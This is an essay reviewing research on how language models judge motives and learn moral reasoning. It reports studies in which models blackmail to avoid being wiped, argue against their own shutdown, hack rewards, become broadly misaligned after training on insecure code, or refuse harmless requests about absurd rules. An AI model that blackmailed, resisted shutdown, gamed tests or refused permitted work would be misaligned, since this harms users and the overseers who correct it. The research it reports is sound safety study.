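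A good reader of motives would revise a suspicion by the right amount as evidence came in. A reader who always assumed that whistleblowers mean well would misjudge every spiteful one, even if most do mean well. People's average hostility rating rose by 1.70 points when Bauer went to the newspaper instead of the compliance department. The ratings from Wu and Dreher's five models rose by less, between 0.23 and 1.32 points. It is uncertain whether the models should have given this clue more weight, because Bauer might have chosen the newspaper out of fear that the hospital would cover the matter up.

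The models' tendency to assume good motives matters more if developers use them to label cases for other systems. Like annotators who presume good intentions, the models would label a spiteful doctor as dutiful whenever the text left out her motive. Wu and Shi point out that correcting the model's answers could reduce how much it overstates virtue but would not supply the missing malice. Training it to mention malice more often, without changing how it represents motives internally, would only make it overstate malice too.

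The evidence for these conclusions about motive is limited. The two studies share a first author and much of their human data, their stories are all about whistleblowing, and the internal readings come from one model of modest size. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) found that models can also miss small changes of wording that alter people's verdicts, so a model that agrees with people on one version of a story may not agree with them on another. Schmitt is also guilty in every version, and the stories don't say what happened after the report. The studies therefore can't show how a model would judge Bauer if he had acted from duty and ruined an innocent colleague.

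## Does it matter whether examples show reasons and motives?

A training example can include the annotator's reason as well as a case and a verdict. An honest reason can make an example informative even when the motive and outcome are both good or both bad. Suppose a spiteful doctor's report ruins an innocent colleague, and the annotator writes "unacceptable, because she did it out of spite". Because the motive and outcome are both bad, the verdict alone doesn't show which rule he follows. His reason rules out judging by outcome alone. It also makes it unlikely that he accepts any act with either a good motive or a good outcome, because he would then have had to mention the bad outcome too.

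Researchers have recently tested whether language models learn differently when their examples include reasons or suggest that whoever produced them had a good or bad motive. Most of these experiments measure how a model behaves after training, not how well it judges other people.

### Refusing to blackmail, with and without reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop its Claude models from misbehaving in invented dilemmas. In one, an AI that handles a company's email learns that a man called Kyle is about to have the AI wiped and that he is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair unless he called off the wipe. In others, the AI could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests.

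The researchers first generated many similar dilemmas and fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well. This reduced misconduct only to 15%. They then generated new answers with an added instruction, such as to think carefully about the role of AI and admit uncertainty, and removed the instruction before training. The assistant also behaved well in these answers, but it discussed the ethics of its situation more often. Training on them reduced misconduct to about 3%.

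The most efficient examples were the least similar to the test. In these, a user faces a dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. In one, a security engineer at a power company asks whether automated defences should be allowed to shut down more of the grid without human approval. An earlier automated response had accidentally cut off 47,000 customers. Claude declines to name a threshold, asks why the earlier response failed, and suggests automating only the steps that are easy to reverse.

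The table shows the results. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Training examples | Misconduct in the test dilemmas |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| Good conduct in similar dilemmas, 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Good conduct with ethical reasons, about 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| Good conduct with ethical reasons, about 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users in dilemmas, 3 million tokens | About 1% |
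| Advice to users, without the final rewriting of answers | 19% |

Training on the advice also generalised better. The model trained on it did better on a broader set of automated tests than the models trained on either amount of test-like material. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

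All this evidence comes from one developer testing its own models. It is also about the models' own conduct, so it doesn't show whether they became better at judging someone like the spiteful doctor. The "reasons" are the explanations the assistant gives the user, which may or may not show understanding.

### Was it the reasons or just better answers?

As a final step in making the advice examples, Claude reread each conversation alongside part of its constitution, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. Claude then rewrote the answer to fit the constitution as closely as possible. Leaving out this step raised misconduct from about 1% to 19%. But rewriting an answer can improve its advice, tone and attention to detail as well as the reasons it gives, so the comparison doesn't show which improvement mattered.

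The earlier comparison has a similar weakness, because the instruction that worked best also told the model to be transparent, follow established rules and leave final decisions to humans. The plainer answers also contained some reasons. In one, an AI that assesses ship damage refuses to sabotage a competitor because doing so would compromise its integrity. The two sets of answers therefore differed in the amount of ethical discussion, and probably in other ways too.

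A better test would keep the advice the same and change only the reasons. de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, came close to this by training a small open model on everyday advice about food, pets and pest control. One set of answers justified the advice partly by animal suffering. Another kept the practical recommendations but gave ordinary practical reasons instead. The model trained on the first set showed more concern for animals in its answers to 200 new prompts. This is partly to be expected, since the second set gave the model much less practice in expressing such concern.

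In their simplest experiment, which did not involve ethics, they trained a model on mathematics problems whose final answers always appeared in a box, then asked it questions on other subjects. It boxed 10.3% of its answers to those questions. Stating the policy of boxing answers in every training answer as well ("I always put my final answer in" a box) raised the figure to 94.5%.

But a sentence that didn't mention boxes, "This is one question from a larger set of problems", raised the figure to 62.5%. Other filler sentences had smaller effects, down to 21.5%, and de la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for the result. The result suggests that some of the benefit of adding reasons to examples may come from changing the form of the answer, regardless of what the reasons say. An experiment on moral advice would need a version in which the answers are just as long and careful but the added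 sentences give no moral reason.

Reasons can also strengthen a bad lesson. De la Fuente and Conmy trained models to argue against being shut down, and the models did so most strongly when the training answers explained why their continued operation mattered. In one test, a model played a help-desk assistant at a university that was moving to a new system. The user repeatedly asked for a short incident note, but the model kept urging the university not to shut it down, citing the experience it had built up. If giving reasons improves generalisation, it will do so for bad reasons too.

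### Reasons in documents and stories

Anthropic also tried to teach reasons before showing a model any examples of how to answer users. The company had Claude write imitation blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts about the constitution, along with stories about AI characters who behave well. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on this material and then on ordinary conversations. Training on a large collection of these documents and stories reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. Many of them described difficult but ordinary conversations and narrated how the AI character reached its decisions.

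In a passage of the constitution that *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces, Anthropic writes that it is less interested in Claude's "ethical theorizing" than in Claude knowing how to be ethical in a specific context. Kant's physician, who knows many excellent rules but misapplies them, lacks the same ability.

The stories may also have worked without teaching reasons. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude treated the blackmail dilemma as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in science fiction might. In another test, misconduct was more common when the AI in the dilemma had a name other than Claude. Stories about well-behaved AIs could change what a model predicts an AI character will do, even if the narration gave no reasons. The researchers acknowledge that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have been enough.

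Li and colleagues developed a related method called *Model Spec Midtraining* in 2026. They train a model on documents about a specification, which sets out how the model should think and behave, then fine-tune it on answers that follow the specification. In the version that de la Fuente and Conmy examined, the specification was a philosophy of impermanence, meant to make a model less inclined to harm people or copy itself elsewhere to survive.

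de la Fuente and Conmy then trained the finished model on harmless, unrelated questions to see how well the lesson lasted. At the worst point, the model that had read the documents first had lost 39% of its improvement in conduct, while a model that had only seen the answers had lost 88%. They ran this comparison only once. They also found that the fine-tuning on answers made the model worse at a difficult science test, apparently because another model had written the answers. Mixing in harmless answers that the model had written itself restored most of the lost ability.

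The evidence on how long such lessons last is mixed. Kutasov and colleagues found that the improvement lasted through further training by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries different actions and rewards strengthen those that score well. But they had chosen tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour, so this was an easy test. Jose and Stastny (2026) report in *Shallow Beliefs* that Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI found the effects of similar early training often did not persist through later training.

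### The same code with a different motive

An example can also suggest why the person or machine that produced it acted that way. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies insecure code without warning the user. The models then began to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*, because one narrow kind of misconduct had spread to many others.

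How often misaligned answers appear depends on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues counted them 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) gives an example from a different model. The version trained on secure code completed a text with "end the friendship", while the version trained on insecure code completed the same text with a plan to track the people down and confront them with a gun.

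Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a computer security class. These models did not show broad misalignment on the standard questions.

The two data sets work like a large contrast pair, in which the assistant's code stays the same and only the request changes. The assistant seems to be harming a user who trusts it in one data set and is helping a teacher in the other. Its apparent intention and motive both change, so the comparison can't separate intention from motive. The comparison also concerns the motive of the assistant that the model is learning to imitate, whereas in the studies of Dr Bauer, models had to interpret someone else's motive.

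According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the original researchers suggested that the teaching request explains the code without any need to assume that the assistant is malicious. An invented calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a learner starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that the assistant is malicious. A malicious assistant puts a security hole in 90% of its programs, and a well-meaning one does so by mistake in 5%. One insecure program raises the probability of malice to about 15%, a second to 77% and a third to 98%. If the user has asked for insecure code, both kinds of assistant would supply it equally often, so the probability stays at 1% however many examples the learner sees.

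A network doesn't carry out this calculation during training, though the result may be similar. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that the assistant means well but knows little about security, which would explain the code just as well. If models inferred this, training on insecure code should make them worse at programming without making them praise Nazis. An explanation based on inferred intent therefore has to account for why models infer malice rather than incompetence.

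### Does the learner have to infer a motive?

A simpler explanation, which doesn't require any inference about motives, is that the teaching request makes the insecure code unsurprising. A model that would already write such code on request has little to learn from examples of it, so training changes it less.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) provide some support for it in *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained a model on Spanish answers written in capital letters, but added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every example. When they removed the instruction after training, the model answered in English and still often used capitals. The instruction had already accounted for the Spanish, so the model mainly learned the capitals. They call this method *inoculation prompting*.

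They then added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the examples of insecure code. When tested without the instruction after training, the model still wrote insecure code but misbehaved far less in other conversations. This instruction gives the assistant a bad motive and the teaching request gives it a good one, yet both limit the spread of misconduct, so the context doesn't have to make the assistant innocent. It may only have to explain the behaviour, so that the model can reproduce it without changing its usual character. A similar instruction about writing code, with no mention of any flaw, didn't limit the spread.

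Tan and colleagues nevertheless think that perceived malice is involved, and they propose that the instruction "explains away" the malice. One of their own results makes this hard to assess. A model they trained to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, also became misaligned, even though such tastes aren't malicious. A model trained on popular tastes did not. Perhaps the first model associated the odd tastes with a strange or hostile character. But the instruction about malice reduced the misconduct here as well, which suggests that unpopular tastes and malice are connected inside the model in some way that nobody has fully explained.

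Nadaf looked for an effect of intent at the start of training. He calculated how the first adjustment to a model's internal numbers would change the probability of misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The adjustment from unexplained insecure code favoured those answers slightly more than the adjustment from the same code with a teaching purpose. After training, however, the model gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time if it had learned from the unexplained code, and 4.5% to 8.0% if it had learned from the teaching version, so the original contrast had disappeared or reversed. Nadaf tested only one model, much smaller than the best current ones, so the contrast may depend on a model's size or earlier training.

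### When the innocent explanation fails

Even when the teaching request seems to prevent misalignment, some can remain. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the teaching version and found almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they put the same questions inside a message about preparing materials for a class, with a note that the answer was "for legitimate purposes only", misaligned answers rose to 7.1%. For instance, the model answered a question about gender roles thoughtfully in the standard test, but wrote that women belong in the kitchen when the question came in the classroom message. Models trained on secure code almost never misbehaved with either wording.

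The stated purpose had apparently limited the lesson to situations like those in the training examples, but had not prevented it. Dubiński and colleagues call this *conditional misalignment*. The effect varies between models. GPT-4o, trained on the same teaching examples, gave misaligned answers only 0.3% to 0.4% of the time in similar tests.

Inoculation prompts can leave a similar weakness, and it can be hard to predict which wording will trigger it. In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on answers that fit Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without the instruction, most of the trained models rarely or never called themselves Hitler. But some often did when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters", apparently because they had connected the behaviour to the instruction's words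 regardless of their meaning.

A model gave fewer misaligned answers when its training examples included reasons. Dubiński and colleagues trained models to give wrong answers to trivia questions, under an instruction that presented this as a game. One model's examples included the written reasoning before each answer, which could explain that the user wanted a wrong answer, and the other model's examples left it out. In later tests that repeated the training instruction, the model trained with the reasoning gave misaligned answers 3.1% of the time, compared with 6.3% for the other model. This supports the idea that an innocent reason limits what a model learns from bad conduct, though the difference is only 3.2 percentage points.

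It might be more convenient to teach a model the innocent explanation in advance. Jose and Stastny tried this for *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score without doing the task, for example by making a program stop before anyone can test it. They trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as an acceptable way to help developers find weaknesses in their tests. Afterwards the model produced favourable descriptions of reward hacking and arguments for it in debate. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on programming problems where it could cheat.

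Cheating made the model more misaligned in other situations, despite its stated approval of cheating. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combined ten measures of misconduct, models that had read the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to cheat without reading them. Models told during training that cheating was acceptable behaved much better, about as well as those that had never learned to cheat. However, Jose and Stastny report that a replication by Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from such instructions.

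In another experiment, documents that linked reward hacking with particular ethical views did lead models to adopt those views after the models learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association but do not easily replace an old one, such as the association between cheating and being a bad assistant. A model can therefore repeat an innocent explanation convincingly without that explanation changing what it learns from later examples.

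### An agent taught by a judge

Another way to provide reasons is to have someone correct a learner's mistakes and explain them. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) describes an artificial agent designed to learn this way. The agent has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge in a simple grid world. People sometimes fall into the water, and they drown unless the agent rescues them. If the agent steps onto a part of the bridge where someone is standing, it pushes that person into the water.

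A moral judge, who can be a person or a program, watches the agent. If the agent ignores someone in the water, the judge tells it that it should have rescued them because they were drowning. The agent adds the rule "if someone is drowning, rescue them" to its list if it is missing, and ranks it above the rule it had followed instead, such as "if someone is on the bridge, wait". From then on, it considers only the actions that fit its highest-ranking duty. The agent could not have learned from the label "wrong" alone which duty it had violated or which fact had created that duty.

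Baum and colleagues didn't test the design, but Dargasz (2025) built and tested a version of it in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*. Someone fell into the water in 631 of 1,000 trials, and the agent carried out a rescue every time. The judge had taught the agent to put the duty to rescue ahead of the duty to wait, and it pushed someone off the bridge in exactly the 44 trials where the two conflicted.

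An agent trained only on rewards did better in the same world. It pushed nobody and made rescues in 874 trials. It had learned that it could wait for the bridge to clear and still reach a drowning person in time. It had also learned where one person would fall in, and went there beforehand. The agent taught with reasons often finished its delivery, which ended the trial, before that person fell.

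Dargasz argues that reasons should carry over better when such details change, and the agent did keep its priorities when she made the dangers random. But its priorities were too rigid. In 1,000 trials where people drowned quickly and the two duties always conflicted, it arrived in time for only 413 rescues and pushed someone off the bridge 450 times. The judge's ranking had not included how likely the rescue was to succeed. A particularist would recognise the problem, since the weight a reason deserves can change with the circumstances.

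*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) extends the design to language models. Its example is a therapy assistant that has to decide when a risk of self-harm justifies breaking a patient's confidence. The paper mentions two working prototypes but leaves a full evaluation for later. In the grid world, the agent receives a list of the morally relevant facts, such as that someone is drowning. But a system told "you should have given her less credit, because she reported him out of spite" would need some way to recognise spite before it could use the correction.

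## How can judgement be told apart from imitation?

A learner can memorise reasons as well as verdicts. A medical student might hear in a lecture that the spiteful doctor was right to report her colleague, because the fraud was real, and get full marks for repeating this in an exam. The examiner would still not know whether the student could have worked it out himself, or what he would say about a doctor who reported a colleague without checking the bills.

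### What understanding adds to a right verdict

In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), the philosopher Alison Hills distinguishes knowing that an act is wrong from understanding why it is wrong. A person can come to know that an act is wrong by hearing it from someone reliable. To understand why, in Hills's account, she must also be able to follow an explanation, give one in her own words, and draw the conclusion from the reasons herself. She must be able to draw conclusions this way in similar cases too, where some of the reasons, and perhaps the conclusion, are different.

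Hills's example is Eleanor, who enjoys meat but realises that eating it raises moral questions. She asks a trustworthy friend instead of thinking about them herself. The friend tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Hills accepts that Eleanor may now know that it is wrong. But if somebody offered her meat grown in a laboratory, she would have to ask her friend again.

Hills argues that people have strong reasons not to settle moral questions by just taking someone else's word. Her example is Eleanor, who believes eating meat is wrong only because a friend told her so. Eleanor can't justify her conduct to others. When she turns down a steak, she also isn't responding to whatever makes eating it wrong, so Hills thinks her act lacks moral worth. Hills doesn't object to asking for advice, as long as the person then thinks it through.

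Paulina Sliwa replied in 2012 that people often rely on each other's moral judgement and that it is sensible to do so. A doctor who knows she loathes a colleague has good reason to distrust her own view of whether the evidence justifies reporting the colleague. She may do better to ask a fair-minded friend and do what he says. Sliwa thinks Eleanor's case seems odd for other reasons. One is that the ethics of eating meat is controversial, so it is unclear why anyone should treat Eleanor's friend as an authority.

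Sliwa seems right that deferring can be responsible. But her reply doesn't undermine Hills's distinction, because the doctor who defers still can't judge the next case alone. A system trained only on labels starts out much like Eleanor, with verdicts but no explanations. Unlike her, it has enough verdicts to look for a pattern, and testing it on altered cases can help show whether it found the right one.

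### The facsimile problem

Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) apply a similar distinction to machines in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*. Moral *performance* is producing acceptable answers, and moral *competence* is producing them based on the considerations that matter. They call the difficulty of telling imitation from competence the facsimile problem.

The problem is worse for language models than for students because the models are trained on so much text. Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author of the paper, told UAB Reporter (2026) that this text already includes the published test questions and the commentary on them. The paper therefore recommends new questions designed to expose a model that relies on familiar text. In one, artificial insemination makes a father the half-brother of his own child. A model that matches the story to its training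 text might condemn it as incest, although no relatives have slept together.

The other main proposal is to vary the details of a case systematically. Some changes should affect the answer. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but it is usually fine if it keeps a surprise party secret. Other changes, such as whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday, should make no difference. Stanford's *Moral evaluations*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, compares this with two chess positions that look almost identical but need different moves because one pawn has shifted.

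Deciding which changes to a case are morally relevant takes moral judgement. Moving the spiteful doctor's report from Monday to Tuesday should not affect the verdict, unless the hospital is choosing between her and her colleague for a promotion on Tuesday afternoon. Test designers have to notice that exception before they can fault a model for missing it.

### Finding the facts that matter

Few tests have worked like this. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the ethics of language models. All but one required verdicts, and 75% compared the models' judgements with a reference answer. Only 48% required justifications, and 4% tested whether a model could recognise that it needed more information. Just one paper gave models a raw stream of events from which to pick out what mattered.

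The 2025 experiments by Kilov and colleagues were an early attempt to fill this gap. Three of the six models did worse than people once irrelevant details surrounded the relevant ones. But the two experiments used different stories, so the added details may not explain the whole drop in performance. The readers who compared the answers may also have responded partly to style.

A year later, much of the same team reached a more favourable result with a better-controlled design. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 short cases. They made distracting versions of each by adding irrelevant details, putting an unrelated emotional story in front, or placing the case after somebody else's conversation with a chatbot. Eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, listed the morally relevant features of the original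 and distracting versions.

The researchers turned each feature into an embedding, found its closest match in the other list, and averaged the similarity scores. A model's lists for unrelated cases averaged between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model, while its lists for clean and distracting versions of the same case averaged between 0.80 and 0.86. In several conditions, a much smaller model scored about as low as models did on unrelated cases, which shows that the measure can detect failure.

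But an average similarity score can hide the loss of the most important feature. Suppose a model lists ten features of the doctor's case, including her grudge. In the distracting version, it finds the other nine, each with a similarity of 0.86, but misses the grudge, whose closest match scores 0.61. The average is still 0.835, which would count as a good result. In the study, the distractions often changed how many features the models listed, and the researchers can't rule out that some of these changes were moral. They also point out that a model could score perfectly by giving the same vague list every time.

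Listing the same features doesn't guarantee the same verdict either. The emotional stories came from an earlier study by Shaw and colleagues, which found that such stories could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases.

These tests check only that irrelevant changes make no difference. A system that ignored every change would pass them, so a good test also has to change something relevant. Seth Lazar, a philosopher who worked on all three studies from this group, describes such a test in his essay *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* His group asked models to help people get round rules. Some of the rules were unjust, absurd or imposed by someone with no authority, and helping would harm nobody. In other cases, refusing was clearly justified.

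OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in both kinds of case, and xAI's Grok helped with both. Claude and Gemini distinguished the two better. Lazar blames the way developers train models to follow rules, not a lack of ability. That may be right, since a model can recognise that a rule is absurd and still refuse to help anyone break it. If so, the test measures whether models act on their judgement as well as how good it is.

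### One exam, marked in two ways

*MoReBench* (2025) attempts to grade moral reasoning using 1,000 dilemmas and 23,018 criteria, written by 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy. A criterion might require an answer to identify a particular risk, or to avoid recommending something illegal. Each criterion has a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically harmful).

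In an invented example of the scoring, four criteria have weights of +3, +2, +1 and −3. The fourth describes something harmful, and an answer earns three points for avoiding it, so nine points are available. An answer that meets the first and third criteria and avoids the fourth earns 3 + 1 + 3 = 7 points, or 78%. Another language model decides which criteria the answer meets.

Researchers graded what fourteen models wrote while thinking. The models met about 81% of the criteria on avoiding harm but only about 48% of those on weighing considerations against each other. Their scores were almost unrelated to how well they did in mathematics or programming. When later researchers graded models' final answers, most scores were around 70%.

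It is hard to say whether 70% is good. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, point out that the philosophers wrote lists of criteria while the models wrote essays, and that even a good essay doesn't mention everything. A check in *MoReBench* gives this some support. Experts wrote answers of about 500 words to 30 of the dilemmas, and although these were meant to be good, they averaged only 0.53 to 0.55, apparently out of 1.

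Zhu and Lazar therefore gave models the philosophers' task of writing a list of criteria for each dilemma, using 100 of the dilemmas. The same judge checked how many of the philosophers' points appeared in each model's lists, giving important points more weight.

| Model | Score for its essay | Philosophers' points in its list |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
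| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |

They also changed how the essays were marked. *MoReBench* had told its experts to write criteria that most good answers would meet and that did not depend on one line of argument. GPT-5.4 flagged many criteria as breaking this rule, often by making several demands at once, and proposed new wording, which Gemini 3.1 Pro checked. The two models rewrote 44% of the 11,450 criteria. The average score for the same essays rose from 70.9% to 89.3%.

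Most of the apparent shortfall therefore came from how the experts had worded the criteria. From the original results alone, a reader could easily have concluded that models overlook nearly a third of what matters. The two models that did the rewriting were also graded, but their scores rose by about as much as the other models' scores.

The new results are weaker evidence of understanding. After the rewriting, Gemma 3 4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, scored 89.0%, slightly more than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Either small models reason about ethics as well as large ones, or the exam has become too easy to show a difference. One way to find out would be to mark the deliberately poor answers *MoReBench*'s experts wrote and see whether the new criteria raise their scores just as much.

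Writing a list of criteria also requires less than understanding does on Hills's account. A model can include "considers whether the accuser had a grudge" in every list about an accusation without knowing what follows if she did. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that a model could do well at this task and still fail to notice what matters in a messier situation. They say their results don't settle whether models reach their judgements for the right reasons.

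### When the wording changes the verdict

A judge who understands a case should give the same verdict when someone rewords the question without changing its meaning. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) tested this with dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes have failed and the model must choose which of two groups should die. The researchers swapped the order of the options, changed the punctuation, or replaced the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)".

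The most stable of the four models they tested this way, Llama 3.1 70B, gave the same answer to all 16 wordings in only 12.6% of the dilemmas. This figure makes the model look less consistent than it was, because a single changed answer was enough for a dilemma to count as inconsistent. On average, each rewording changed about 21% of the model's answers. Changing the labels alone changed 20%, although the labels have no moral meaning.

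Smaller models were much less stable. With the new labels, Llama 2 7B nearly always chose "(B)" when it gave a valid answer. An earlier study had concluded that this model preferred to save old people over young ones. Oh and Demberg found that the model mostly chose "Case 1", where the study had usually put the option that saved the old people.

In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) repeated a 2025 experiment by Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl, who had concluded that models become more utilitarian when they reason before answering. The two dilemmas were the familiar runaway trolley problem and the footbridge case, in which the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man off a bridge in front of it. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl had only named the dilemma and asked "Should I pull the lever?" or its equivalent. Himmelreich also tried describing the situation in full and asking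 whether the act was morally permissible.

The table shows how often some of the models said yes.

| Model and dilemma | "Should I?", dilemma named | "Should I?", dilemma described | "Is it permissible?", dilemma named |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, trolley | 14% | 100% | 99% |
| o3-mini, trolley | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini, footbridge | 7% | 0% | 92% |
| o3-mini, footbridge | 2% | 71% | 53% |

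GPT-4o said yes to sacrificing one person for five only 14% of the time, but it refused or gave no clear answer 69% of the time. It said yes almost every time to the other two versions of the question, so the 14% doesn't show the moral reluctance it seemed to. The result was also unstable, since the same version of the model had said yes to the same question 30% of the time nine days earlier.

Himmelreich treats the rewordings as equivalent, but "should I?" and "may I?" are different questions. Someone could consistently think that an act is permissible and still advise against it. That difference can't explain GPT-4o's answers, because describing the dilemma had the same effect without changing the question. It might explain GPT-4o-mini's answers about the footbridge, but that model's 92% may not reflect any moral view, since it also said yes to the trolley dilemma when Himmelreich swapped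 the meanings of "yes" and "no".

These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and o3-mini's consistent answers to the trolley problem suggest that reasoning before answering can help. But the way researchers ask still affects newer models' results. RIET Lab tested whether twelve frontier models could apply a given moral principle and traced much of their poor performance to the required answer format and how it had framed the task.

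People are inconsistent too. In a 1981 experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants chose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When told that one programme would save 200 people for certain, 72% chose it. When told that 400 would die, which comes to the same thing, only 22% did. Training in philosophy doesn't seem to help much. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found in 2012 that the order of a set of moral dilemmas affected philosophers' judgements about as much as other people's.

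Neither Oh and Demberg nor Himmelreich tested their rewordings on people, so their figures for models can't be compared directly with human ones. Other studies suggest that people and models are sensitive to different things. Oh and Demberg cite work by Tjuatja and colleagues in which typing errors changed models' answers to survey questions, although people are known to cope with such errors. In 2025, Cheung, Maier and Lieder gave moral dilemmas to both people and models. Most of the models tended to answer "no", so their advice flipped when the researchers reversed the question, while people showed no such tendency.

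The words "saved" and "die" draw attention to different aspects of the same facts, so a person who changes her mind when one replaces the other may be responding to something morally relevant, but unevenly. The labels "(A)" and "(B)" have no bearing on who should live, so a verdict that depends on them can't rest entirely on reasons, even if a good explanation comes with it.

### Would passing be enough?

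Suppose a future model passed every such test by explaining its verdicts well, handling unfamiliar cases, and changing a verdict only when something relevant changed. Philosophers would still disagree about whether these abilities are moral understanding or only evidence of it.

Hills's account seems to favour the first view, because the items on her list are all abilities. A system that really had them all would apparently understand, whatever it was made of. Lazar also describes competence as an ability to recognise, understand and act on reasons. He thinks the best test of it is *coherence*, meaning whether a model's judgements about different cases make sense together. Current models can easily produce a justification for either side of a single case, but it is harder to produce justifications across many cases that don't contradict each other.

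His group tested coherence by writing seven versions of a statement, each better than the last in one respect. A model compared each version with the same alternative and should have chosen the better versions more often. The best models scored between 70% and 80%, while a model trained only to predict text scored 10%.

The case for the second view is that people use competence to explain performance, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* points out. A pupil gets new sums right because he understands fractions. If understanding fractions only meant getting the sums right, it couldn't explain why he gets them right. The philosopher Ned Block made a related argument in 1981 by imagining a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length. It would converse sensibly but have no intelligence. Similarly, a machine with a stored verdict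 and explanation for every possible moral case would pass every test without considering any reasons.

No one could build such a machine. A case with only 30 details that could each go either way has more than a billion versions, so a model that does well on a random sample of them can't have memorised them all and must have some general method. Block's argument gives a good reason to think the method matters, but it doesn't make altered cases weak evidence. A more realistic danger is that the method works only on cases like the ones in the test, as with the networks that recognised waterbirds by the water.

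The two views differ less in practice than they seem to. Even if understanding is an ability, it covers far more cases than anyone can test, so a good score is still only evidence that a model has it. The views can conflict when a model's answers are good but its internal workings suggest that it reached them in an odd way. Researchers have found models that share people's verdicts on a whistleblower but not their reading of his motives. On Hills's account, this can count as a failure if it shows up in the models' explanations. If it showed up only inside the model, it would still worry someone who cares about the method, but it might not worry someone who cares only about the ability.

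The Stanford notes ask whether people would meet the same standard. Often they wouldn't. Most people who distinguish between Mikhail's two versions of the loop case can't say why, so by Hills's standard they don't understand their own verdicts. But they are responding to a difference that many philosophers think matters, so it would be odd to call their verdicts imitation.

A stricter standard of moral competence also requires being motivated by moral reasons and concerned for others. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* concludes that current models don't meet this standard. Better answers alone would not be enough, because someone can know what a caring person would say without caring.

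## What is missing without emotion or anything at stake?

Caring about other people affects a doctor in at least three ways. It helps her notice things like the odd billing codes or the fear on the face of the man she has accused. It probably helped her learn her values, when as a child she hit someone, saw him cry and felt bad. And it makes her more likely to act on what she decides she ought to do.

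Emotion may therefore do three things: draw attention to what matters and give it weight, teach people their values, and move them to act. These effects can occur separately, so evidence for one is only weak evidence for the others. Someone who learned her values through feeling might later lose the feeling and keep most of the values. A machine trained on people's moral verdicts might learn what emotion taught those people without having any emotion itself.

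### The case for feeling

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume argues that people who examine a wilful murder will find motives, actions and a death, but won't find the wrongness until they look into themselves and find disapproval. He also argues that reason alone can't move anybody to act. People can use it to work out how to get what they want, or whether the thing they fear exists, but they must already want or fear something. Since moral judgements do move people to act, he concludes that they can't come from reason alone. This view is called *sentimentalism*.

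Hume also thought that when we praise an action, we are really praising the motive that produced it and treating the action as a sign of that motive. An observer who praised the spiteful doctor's report would withdraw that praise after learning why she made it.

Present-day sentimentalists disagree about how much feeling a moral judgement needs. Jesse Prinz holds that to think an act wrong is to have a sentiment, which is a disposition to feel anger or disgust when others do it and guilt or shame when you do it yourself. In his view, someone without these dispositions could use the word "wrong" correctly but would only be reporting what other people condemn.

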